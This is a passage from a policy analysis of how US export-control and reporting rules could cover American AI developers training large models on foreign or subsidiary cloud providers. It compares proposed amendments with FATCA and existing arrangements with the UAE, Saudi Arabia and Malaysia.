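A developer could try to avoid filing by having a foreign contractor, or a joint venture in which it held 49 percent, sign the lease. The FBAR rules partly address this problem, because an American who sets up a company to evade reporting counts as having an interest in that company's accounts. BIS could adopt a similar clause and add the word "use", so that a developer whose engineers trained models on the machines would have to report them no matter who signed the lease.

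### Extending provider duties to foreign subsidiaries of American clouds

Under the subsidiary amendment, BIS would expand the definition of a US IaaS provider in section 7.301 to include any foreign company that a US person owns or controls. It could take the ownership test from the Iran or outbound-investment rules. An American cloud's Norwegian subsidiary would then have to identify its own customers and tell Commerce about reportable runs, either directly or through its parent.

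The amendment would close a gap in the coverage of foreign developers. A French company that rented from an American cloud's Norwegian subsidiary would come under both duties, even if the subsidiary owned the chips. But the amendment alone would not require a report on an American developer renting in its own name, because the US-person exclusion would still apply. The Norwegian subsidiary would have to report the Delaware company only if that company rented through its Irish subsidiary.

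If BIS adopted the subsidiary and threshold amendments together, the rules would cover American developers on every American-controlled cloud, wherever the machines were. If it adopted only the threshold amendment, an American cloud could move its largest clusters into a foreign subsidiary and keep serving American developers without reporting them.

Order 13984's definition of a US person leaves out foreign subsidiaries, so the president would have to amend the order or issue a new one to cover them. If BIS put the legal duty on the American parent, just as the Iran rules penalize the parent, it would meet less resistance abroad and could enforce the rule more easily. Section 7.305 of the cloud proposal, in AGORA's copy, lets Commerce assess a provider's compliance and request an audit of its identification program, and the parent would keep records in the United States that auditors could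 examine.

An American cloud could avoid the amendment by selling enough of the subsidiary to fall below the ownership threshold, or by leasing the chips to a local partner that ran the service under its own name. Either restructuring would be expensive, and most large clouds want control of their data centres. The developer could avoid the amendment much more cheaply by renting from a company that no American cloud controls, such as Firmus.

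### Making access to Americans conditional on identification

The access condition would use American customers and cloud companies as leverage over providers that Washington can't regulate directly. The cloud proposal already contained a small version of it. Under section 7.308(f), an American provider would have to suspend supply to a foreign reseller that failed to comply with the rules on training reports and didn't fix the problem. BIS could extend this to all non-US providers with two prohibitions. The first would bar US persons from renting more than a set amount of computing power from a foreign provider unless it had certified that it identified its large customers and reported their training runs. The second would bar American clouds from leasing machines from a foreign provider, or supplying it with capacity, unless it had made the same certification.

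A certified Norwegian company would report to Commerce, or to its American cloud partner, which would pass the report on. The doubly excluded row of the coverage table would change from "No" to "Yes" in both columns. If the certificate covered all customers, not just American ones, the row for foreign developers using non-US providers abroad would also change, but only for providers that wanted American business. For example, Nscale leases chips to Microsoft at Narvik, so it would have to report any reportable run by ByteDance at Glomfjord.

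Banking again offers a model. Since 2001, American banks have had to record who owns each foreign bank that holds an account with them and which agent in the United States can receive legal papers for it. If a foreign bank ignores an American subpoena, the Treasury or the Justice Department can make the American bank end the relationship within ten business days. Under FATCA, a foreign bank that refuses to report its American customers can lose 30 percent of certain payments it receives from the United States.

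Heim and colleagues discussed a similar condition for whole countries, under which the United States would sell advanced chips only to countries whose governments had adopted adequate oversight. They compared this to the way access to American banks depends on compliance with anti-money-laundering standards. They warned that it could hurt the American chip industry and would work only while the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips. The access condition would not depend on chip sales or a technological lead, but it would influence only companies that deal with Americans.

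That limit matters less than it seems, because a Norwegian provider with only French customers could ignore the condition but would have no American developer to report. Complying has also become easier since November 2026. A data centre that buys Nvidia chips already has to ask its customers where they are headquartered and who owns them, so the condition would mostly add a check on size and a report.

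Prohibiting a lease is harder to justify legally than asking about it, because a ban is a much stronger measure. Under IEEPA, the president would have to explain how a lease from a friendly country's company contributes to a foreign threat. Congress would almost certainly have to pass a statute, since BIS could achieve only part of the prohibition through chip licences.

A developer could try to evade the condition by renting through a foreign subsidiary, unless BIS extended the prohibition to American-owned companies. A provider could set up a separate company for its American customers and certify only that one. After FATCA, some foreign banks turned Americans away to avoid the paperwork, and some data centres might do the same.

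### How each change affects American developers

The table shows who would report an American developer's training run under each change, assuming the run is large enough to count and the provider knows about it. The purchase report uses the FBAR's location test.

| American developer's provider and data centre | Threshold amendment | Purchase report | Subsidiary amendment | Access condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
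| US cloud, US | US cloud | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| US cloud, abroad | US cloud | Developer | Nobody | Nobody |
| Foreign reseller of a US cloud, US | Reseller, through the US cloud | Nobody | Nobody | Reseller |
| Foreign reseller of a US cloud, abroad | Reseller, through the US cloud | Developer | Nobody | Reseller |
| US cloud's foreign subsidiary with its own chips, abroad | Nobody | Developer | Nobody, unless combined with the threshold amendment | Subsidiary |
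| Other non-US provider, US | Only if it is "located in the United States" | Nobody | Nobody | Provider |
| Other non-US provider, abroad | Nobody | Developer | Nobody | Provider |

### One run split between Norway and Malaysia

The Delaware developer wants to train a model with 1.6 × 10^26 operations. It rents 50,000 H100s from the Norwegian company and trains for 53 days, then copies the half-trained model to 50,000 H100s that it has rented from a Malaysian company and continues for another 53. At 35 percent of peak speed, each half of the run comes to

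50,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 4.57 × 10^6 ≈ 8 × 10^25 operations.

A developer can split a training run among cloud providers, with each provider seeing fewer than 10^26 operations. The developer may have an innocent reason for doing this, since few companies have 100,000 chips free at once.

The threshold and subsidiary amendments would not produce a report, because no American cloud owns or supplies either provider. The other two amendments could cover the run, depending on what BIS counted.

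Under the purchase report, the developer knows about both leases. At peak speed, each could perform about 2.3 × 10^26 operations, below the suggested limit of 3 × 10^26, but together they could perform 4.6 × 10^26. The developer would have to report both if BIS added up its foreign leases over twelve months, as the FBAR adds up accounts, but neither if BIS tested each lease separately. A limit on training runs alone would be ambiguous, because the 2024 proposal didn't say whether training that stops in Norway and resumes in Malaysia is one run. It probably is, since one company is training one model.

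Under the access condition, both providers would have to identify the developer, but neither would know about the other's lease. If the reporting threshold were 10^26 operations performed, neither would have anything to report to Commerce. BIS could fix this by requiring providers to report every lease above, say, 10^26 operations of peak capacity, and adding up the leases itself. To do that, it would need to recognise the same customer in both providers' files. If the developer's Irish subsidiary signed the Malaysian lease, the company names would differ, but the subsidiary's file would still list the two founders as beneficial owners. A listed company with no large shareholders would have no such owners to match, so BIS would also have to ask for the name of the ultimate parent.

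#### What researchers proposed about splitting

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and for decades some customers have tried to avoid these reports by breaking large sums into smaller ones, which is called structuring. Egan and Heim expected developers to do the same with computing power and noted that structuring is a crime. (They date the offence to the PATRIOT Act of 2001, but Congress created it in 1986.) A similar offence for computing would deter some developers, but prosecutors would have to prove that a developer used two providers to avoid a report and not because it couldn't find enough chips in one place.

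Egan and Heim also wanted providers to share information. Competitors that exchange customer lists may break antitrust law, so they recommended that the government publish guidance. They also suggested private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists. Section 7.302(e) of the cloud proposal would have allowed a little sharing, by lifting the proposal's confidentiality limits for "threat information" that American providers share with each other or with a relevant consortium. But an American developer's ordinary lease is unlikely to count as threat information, and the exception doesn't mention foreign providers such as the Norwegian or Malaysian company.

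Heim and colleagues thought the danger was limited if the threshold sat just above the largest existing models. They argued that each new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so a developer would have to divide the work among more than ten providers to stay under the threshold, and few companies can supply even a tenth of such a run. This is a good argument for a run of 10^27 operations, but it doesn't apply to the Delaware developer's run, which is only 60 percent over the threshold and would need to be split between just two providers.

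Their other suggestion, that providers watch the rate at which a customer computes as well as the total, would work better here. At 35 percent of peak, 50,000 H100s would pass 10^26 operations in 66 days, so a rule that counted any cluster capable of reaching the threshold within 90 days would cover both leases. It would also cover many customers who rent such a cluster for only a week, and BIS would have to screen them out.

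Egan and Heim also thought government investigators could run their own checks, because so few companies rent on this scale. That may be the most practical approach for American developers. BIS could compare the reports it received with company accounts and announcements, where a contract of this size seldom stays hidden for long.

### Privacy

The purchase report raises the fewest privacy problems, because a company would be describing its own lease. The threshold amendment would affect only a few large companies, but it raises more problems because cloud providers would give the government their records on Americans who aren't suspected of anything.

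The providers themselves might object to making regular reports on American customers, arguing that the requirement resembles two that courts have stopped. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers without giving the hotel a chance to challenge the demand first. In 2019 a federal judge in New York blocked a city law that required Airbnb to hand over data about its hosts every month.

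The government would answer that Airbnb's reports covered almost everyone who used the service, while these reports would cover a handful of corporate customers and contain little more than a name, a size and dates. It could also point to the bank reports that courts have long accepted. The Stored Communications Act, which the software industry relied on in 2024, lets a provider disclose records with the customer's consent, and a provider could write that consent into any lease of 10,000 chips. The developer might feel it had little choice, but it would at least know about the report in advance.

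Providers could also hold the data and report only suspected violations, as Heim and colleagues suggested. That would protect privacy better, but the government would learn about a run only if the provider suspected the developer of breaking an existing rule. No federal rule now requires an American developer to report anything about a large run, so providers would have no violations to report.

### Duplicate reports

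If BIS adopted every change, Microsoft and OpenAI could both have to report OpenAI's training at Narvik, and the EU might want a notice as well. Companies would reasonably complain about having to describe the same run to different officials on different deadlines.

BIS could reduce the overlap by asking the developer for a full report and the provider for only two or three figures to confirm it. Similarly, under the 2024 developer-reporting proposal, companies that had answered BIS's survey in full would report only changes. If both forms quoted a reference number for each lease, BIS could match them in minutes. A developer could also attach its EU notice, though some runs would be reportable only in the EU, which has a lower threshold.

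### Loss of business to non-US clouds

Both academic papers warned that strict rules in one country would push customers elsewhere. Nobody seems to know how many would leave, and Heim and colleagues called for research into the extent to which businesses would move to avoid oversight.

The cost of filing is unlikely to drive developers to foreign clouds. If the Delaware developer rented 100,000 H100s for 33 days at $2 per chip per hour, the lease would cost about $158 million. BIS estimated 333 hours of paperwork a year for each developer, which would cost less than $67,000 at $200 an hour. A one percent discount from a provider in Norway would save the developer over 20 times that amount.

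A developer has a better reason to leave if it doesn't want officials to know how large its next model will be. The threshold amendment would give American developers that reason to avoid American clouds, and the subsidiary amendment would give foreign developers the same reason to avoid American clouds' subsidiaries. The access condition would treat American and non-US providers more equally, but it might leave American developers with fewer providers to choose from.

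A developer renting machines in Norway would have to file the purchase report whether the cloud company was American or foreign, because the duty would depend on who the developer was and where the machines were. It could avoid the report by training in Virginia. American cloud companies would have little reason to object, but Norwegian ones could fairly complain that the US required the report only for machines abroad. BIS could answer that complaint by reviving the general duty to report large training runs, wherever they take place, and using the purchase report to find out about leases abroad.

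## Agreements with host states

If the Delaware developer told BIS about its lease in Norway, BIS could not make the Norwegian company confirm the figures. The Norwegian government could, because it can pass a law that binds the company, send inspectors into the data centre and decide whether the company's records may leave the country. The US government can't do any of those things, but it can press for cooperation by threatening to withhold chips or American customers.

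No published agreement commits a host state to tell the United States about American developers' training runs. The closest precedent is in tax law. Since 2015, foreign banks have reported their American clients to the US Internal Revenue Service, mostly through their own governments.

### What only the host state can supply

A state may not enforce its laws on another state's territory without permission, as the Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case of 1927. The United States therefore has little power to enforce a subpoena against a Norwegian company with no American presence. BIS's authority over computing services that non-US companies sell is open to dispute, but Norway clearly has authority over companies on its territory, whatever chips they use.

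The same principle applies to inspections by American officials. A Norwegian inspector could count the servers and compare them with the company's invoices, which would expose a provider that reported 5,000 chips when it had rented out 50,000. The inspector could not easily tell what the chips had computed, because the software belongs to the customer.

Norwegian law also limits who may receive customer records, because they contain business secrets and the personal details of founders and staff.

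### From the provider's records to BIS

Suppose the Delaware developer trains a model on 100,000 chips rented from the Norwegian company. The table shows how the record of that lease would reach Washington.

| Step | What it requires | What stands in the way now |
|---|---|---|
| The company records the developer's name, the number of chips and the dates | A legal duty to keep the record in a standard form | No duty tied to training runs, though the company has its own contract and invoices |
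| The company gives the record to a Norwegian regulator | A regulator with power to demand it | No regulator with that task |
| The regulator sends it to Commerce | A law or agreement that releases officials from secrecy and permits the transfer | No agreement |
| BIS compares it with the developer's account | A report from the developer | No federal duty to file one |

Norway has part of the second step in place. Since 2025, data-centre operators have had to register with its communications authority, Nkom. Nkom could probably run a reporting scheme, but the Norwegian parliament would have to give it the job. Once a statute required the report, the company could no longer use the confidentiality of its contract with the developer as a reason to refuse.

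#### Personal data

BIS might try to bypass the regulator and order the company to send its file directly. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that Norway also applies, a foreign authority's demand for personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal-assistance treaty. Article 48 does not rule out the GDPR's other grounds for sending data abroad, but each has its own conditions, and relying on one to satisfy a foreign agency's request would be risky for the company.

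The law covers companies established in Norway whatever their customers' nationality, so it protects the developer's two American founders as well as Europeans. The EU-US Data Privacy Framework would not help either, because it covers transfers to American companies that have signed up to it, and BIS is a government agency.

A report limited to the developer's corporate name, the number of chips and the dates would mostly avoid the GDPR, leaving business secrecy as the main difficulty. But it would have to leave out engineers' login records and the file on beneficial owners, which names the founders and so would link the developer to its Irish subsidiary.

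An agreement could cover the fuller report. Norway would require its providers to report to Nkom, so they would be obeying Norwegian law, and Nkom would send the data on under the agreement, with safeguards for its use. European governments set up their bank reporting this way, and it has mostly survived legal challenges. France's highest administrative court upheld the French agreement in 2019. In May 2023, Belgium's data-protection authority ordered a halt to transfers of data about Americans living there. A Brussels court annulled the order that December, but the authority found breaches again in 2025. A data-centre agreement would involve far fewer people.

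### The tax precedent: FATCA

The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) of 2010 targeted Americans who hid money abroad. Foreign banks must look for American clients, using signs such as a US birthplace or address, and ask new customers where they are tax residents. Each year they report these clients' names, addresses, taxpayer numbers, account balances and some of their income.

The cloud proposal would have required American providers to identify their foreign customers and exempt the Americans from further requirements. Under the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), foreign banks do the reverse, identifying their American customers and exempting nearly everyone else.

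Congress had no direct power over a bank in Oslo, so it used the bank's American income as leverage. If the bank refuses to take part, US payers must withhold 30 percent of certain payments to it, chiefly dividends and interest. Few international banks can do without American investments, so the threat was credible almost everywhere.

#### The two types of agreement

At first, banks that obeyed the statute risked breaking their own countries' privacy and secrecy laws. The Treasury solved this by negotiating intergovernmental agreements, which now cover more than 100 jurisdictions.

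Under a Model 1 agreement, the bank reports to its own tax authority, which passes the data to the IRS. Norway, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Malaysia have such agreements. If the IRS finds that a bank is seriously failing to comply, it notifies the other government. If the problem continues for 18 months, the bank loses its protection from withholding.

Under a Model 2 agreement, the bank reports directly to the IRS, and the bank's government changes any law that would prevent this. For clients who don't consent, the bank reports only combined totals, and the IRS can then ask the other government for their details. Japan and Switzerland chose Model 2, although Switzerland agreed in 2024 to move to Model 1.

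For the Norwegian data centre, Model 1 would mean reporting to Nkom, and Model 2 would mean reporting to BIS with Norway's permission. Model 1 fits European data-protection law better and lets the host government check the figures. Model 2 is quicker to set up because the host needs no new reporting office, but its anonymous totals would hide very little in a data centre with three large tenants.

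#### Cost and quality

FATCA has produced a great deal of information. In *The Offshore World According to FATCA*, Niels Johannesen and colleagues used reports filed under the law to estimate that about 1.5 million American taxpayers held around $4 trillion in foreign accounts in 2018.

Using the reports to catch people proved harder. In 2018 the Treasury's inspector general for tax found that the IRS had spent nearly $380 million on FATCA and was still not prepared to enforce it. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the IRS struggled to match bank reports to tax returns because many had missing or wrong taxpayer numbers. Many of these clients had left the United States as children and never had a number, and the IRS has repeatedly relaxed the requirement to report one for banks in Model 1 countries.

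Banks paid much more than the IRS did. The British government expected its financial firms to spend roughly £1 billion or more in the first years, mostly on new systems and on searching old accounts.

### What carries over to data centres

A version of FATCA for computing power would be much smaller than the original. Probably only a few dozen providers outside the United States rent out clusters big enough for a frontier model, and each has a handful of large customers whom it already knows. These providers would have little need to do the expensive part of FATCA, which is searching millions of old accounts for Americans.

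Matching should be easier for the same reason. BIS could give each developer a number and require it in every large lease. The numbers would be useful only if developers also reported, just as the IRS learns most from a bank report when it can compare the report with a tax return. An agreement with Norway would therefore work best together with the purchase report, in which developers declare what they rent abroad.

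FATCA also deals with Americans who use foreign companies, but its rule would miss the Irish subsidiary. A bank must identify a foreign company's American owners mainly when the company is passive, such as a shell that holds investments. It treats an ordinary operating business as foreign. The Irish company, with its own engineers and a cluster lease, would probably count as an operating business, so a computing agreement would need to require disclosure of the tenant's ultimate parent, whatever the tenant does.

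The content of a bank's report could be adapted well to data centres. A data centre could report how much computing power a customer rented, much as a bank reports a balance, without knowing anything about the customer's model.

The 30 percent penalty would be harder to copy. FATCA applies it to money that foreign banks earn from American investments, but the Norwegian company may have no significant American investments. Its rent from the Delaware developer is probably foreign income for tax purposes, because the machines are in Norway, so Congress would have to create a new category of payment subject to withholding. At the $158 million price used earlier for 100,000 chips over 33 days, a 30 percent deduction would be about $47.5 million. That is enough to matter to a provider, though in a seller's market it might pass the cost on to the developer by raising its price.

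Congress passed FATCA before the Treasury started negotiating agreements with other governments. Those governments signed largely to spare their banks the law's withholding tax and the conflict with local law. A president who asked Norway for a computing agreement today would have no such statute to rely on. He could offer or withhold chips, but it would be hard to justify restricting chips to an ally because American companies train models there.

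### What existing arrangements cover

The United States already has agreements with some host states about who uses American chips, and Malaysia is writing its own rules. Almost all of these agreements and rules are meant to keep chips from China.

#### The United Arab Emirates

When Trump and the Emirati president unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025, their governments promised to improve "Know-Your-Customer protocols" for access to its computing power, which they reserved for large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers (US Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). The governments don't seem to have published the underlying commitments. A second Commerce Department release, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, mentions only "a set of joint commitments" on protecting technology.

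A BIS rule of July 2026, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), is more precise. It lists who may receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence: Emirati government agencies, G42 and its cloud business Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries. The eight are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The exemption applies only if the recipient "and all end users" are approved. Holland & Knight note that the November rule keeps the licence requirement for everyone else.

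If OpenAI rents from G42, no licence is necessary because both names are on the list. The Delaware developer is not on it, so if a remote tenant counts as an end user, which is uncertain, either the chip supplier would need a licence or the developer would have to ask BIS for approval. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide on such a request. American companies may therefore have to identify themselves to BIS before they use a foreign provider's chips in the UAE, but they don't have to say what they will train or, once approved, announce each run.

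The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. To stay on the list after that, they must have become American companies or apply again. BIS didn't explain what becoming an American company involves. If it means incorporating in the United States, the 2024 cloud proposal would have treated them as American providers, and its customer-identification duties would have applied to them in Abu Dhabi. An American tenant would still have been exempt from the training reports.

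G42 is also testing a monitoring system called the Common Operating Picture. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says it cryptographically tracks every workload on G42's clusters and gives "US partners" a live view of who is using American chips. If it works as described, it would record an American developer's training run, and no other foreign provider is known to offer the US government anything similar. But the embassy is promoting the system, and it quotes an American official, Jacob Helberg, calling the framework voluntary. The system's stated aim is to show that nobody is breaking the law. In April 2026 the companies were still "exploring" it, according to the State Department statement in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

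A separate agreement, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement of 2024, covers G42's partnership with Microsoft. The embassy says it sets binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls and data protection. The agreement's text doesn't appear to be public, so it is unclear whether it requires anyone to report large customers.

#### Saudi Arabia

Less is public about the Saudi agreement. The two governments signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership in November 2025. The same week, Commerce allowed Humain and G42 to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or the equivalent, if they met security and reporting requirements, which it did not publish.

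Humain probably has to screen for Chinese users. It is unknown whether it must also tell BIS about American users, such as the unnamed customer that has reserved 50 megawatts. BIS could certainly ask for such reports, because Saudi Arabia is in one of the country groups for which BIS enforces the chip-licence requirement. It could make them a condition of Humain's next licence without a new treaty.

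#### Malaysia

Malaysia introduced a permit for exports of advanced AI chips in July 2025 and notified the WTO of it a year later in *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026). The permit is required under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a law against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. An exporter whose shipment might involve a "restricted activity" must send the ministry a form at least 30 days in advance, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*.

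Baker McKenzie points out in *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* that possible weapons use triggers the permit requirement, so the firm was unsure how closely Malaysia would look at chips going to a Chinese technology company for ordinary AI work. An investment bank quoted in The Vibes' *MIDF* (2025) concluded that the permit didn't apply to chips imported for use in Malaysian data centres. Nobody screens the data centres' customers, American or otherwise, under this rule.

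The limits became obvious in November 2026, when Speedmatrix, the Malaysian unit of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, faced allegations that it had channelled Nvidia chips to Chinese users. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that if the company had bought the chips for its own data centres, he could not see what law he would use to investigate. Megaspeed says it takes American export law extremely seriously. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reported that by 24 November Malaysian agencies were checking the company after all, and the government was preparing a warning to data centres.

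Johari now plans to require operators to tell the government how many AI chips they import and how much electricity they use. He also wants to know which operators and large cloud companies are behind each of the 117 approved projects, 55 of which are running, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Discussing re-exported chips, he added that American authorities could "always check with the government" if they needed confirmation. For now, that offer is the only link between Malaysian records and Washington.

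The data-centre bill should reach parliament in 2027. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) adds that the disclosure will cover only chips subject to American export controls. The ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers in China. An analyst found this understandable, since most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients, and those that provide only space and power may not know who uses the machines.

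OpenAI's name might well appear in the Malaysian files if Firmus opens its sites there, because Johari wants to know the companies behind each project. There is no sign that Malaysia would ask what OpenAI trained. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reports that Johari suggested a licence could be verified where the ultimate customers were American, but that other customers might need fuller checks by US authorities.

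#### Legal assistance and the CLOUD Act

American prosecutors can also seek a foreign provider's records under a mutual legal assistance treaty, by asking the host government to collect evidence for a criminal case. The United States has had such a treaty with Malaysia since 2009. The process is slow. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that the United States itself took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests.

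The CLOUD Act of 2018 created a faster route by letting the US government make agreements under which each country's investigators can send orders directly to the other's providers. The agreement with Britain took effect in 2022 and the one with Australia in 2024, which matters here because Nscale is British and Firmus is Australian. The Act also confirmed that companies under American jurisdiction must produce data they control, wherever they store it, so Microsoft could not refuse a valid warrant just because a file was in Narvik.

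These agreements cover American customers. The Act forbids the foreign government to target Americans, but the FBI may ask a British provider about a company in California. An agreement removes only British legal obstacles. The American order must still be valid under American law, so a court needs jurisdiction over the provider. Nscale's business in West Virginia would probably be enough to give a court jurisdiction over it.

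The orders must also concern a particular suspect and a serious crime, one with a maximum sentence of at least three years. Ignoring a BIS survey carries at most one year in prison, so the FBI could not use the agreement to find out whether a developer had failed to answer. Lying to a federal agency carries up to five years, so if the Delaware developer told BIS it had rented 10,000 chips when it had rented 100,000, investigators could use the British agreement to get a British provider's invoices. The CLOUD Act can help investigators check a report that already looks suspicious, but it can't supply the reports.

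#### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Whose customers someone checks | American customers | Report of a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Users of approved companies' chips | Included, but eight companies have approval in advance | None in the published rule |
| Saudi Arabia | Probably Humain's, under unpublished licence terms | Unknown | Unknown |
| Malaysia's export permit | Nobody's, since it covers shipments | Not included | No |
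| Malaysia's planned disclosure | Data-centre operators', to an extent still undecided | Possibly, by name | Not proposed |
| CLOUD Act agreements (Britain, Australia) | A suspect's provider, after an order | Included | Only as evidence in a case |

### Why host states might agree or refuse

The UAE gained easier access to American chips in return for screening and investment. It had waited months for chips it expected, and Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* describes growing frustration among its leaders before the July rule put it in the same favoured category as old NATO allies. American officials approved the first licences in October 2025, after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a matching amount in the United States, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025).

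Malaysia has a similar interest. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and much of that investment depends on American chips. Under the November rule, when BIS decides on licences in a country, it will consider how well that country enforces its own export controls and coordinates with BIS, The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports. A government that could show BIS a reliable register of customers might get its operators' licences approved faster.

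Those rewards are for keeping chips away from Chinese companies. A host gains much less by reporting Americans. Norway might want to know about a very large training run in its territory for its own reasons, such as electricity planning or the risk of theft, but it could collect that information without sharing it.

A host state might also ask for information in return. In many FATCA agreements, the United States promised that the IRS would send back information on foreigners' American accounts, but the IRS sends much less than it receives. If Norway asked for reports on Norwegian developers renting computing power in Virginia, BIS would have none to send, because it never finalized its 2024 proposal on identifying cloud customers. Reviving that proposal would give the United States information to offer in exchange.

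Other objections are commercial. Providers compete partly on confidentiality, and a developer that disliked the reports could rent computing in a country that doesn't require them. A host government might also worry about giving officials in Washington the plans of a customer that competes with American companies, though this is less of a concern for American customers than for, say, French ones. An agreement with one host would probably just move some leases to other countries, so the United States would need several hosts to sign at about the same time.

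In the November rule, BIS also warned that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and might restrict imports from them, require new chip licences or downgrade their status under American export controls. It could also put foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. A country like Malaysia, which already needs licences for many of its chips, has to take these threats seriously.

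The threatened penalty applies to evasion of the remote-access rule, meaning unlicensed computing for Chinese and similar companies. An American developer that trains its own model in Johor and tells nobody isn't evading that rule, so Malaysia would risk no penalty by leaving the run unreported. BIS would have to legally require such reports before it could punish a country for ignoring them.
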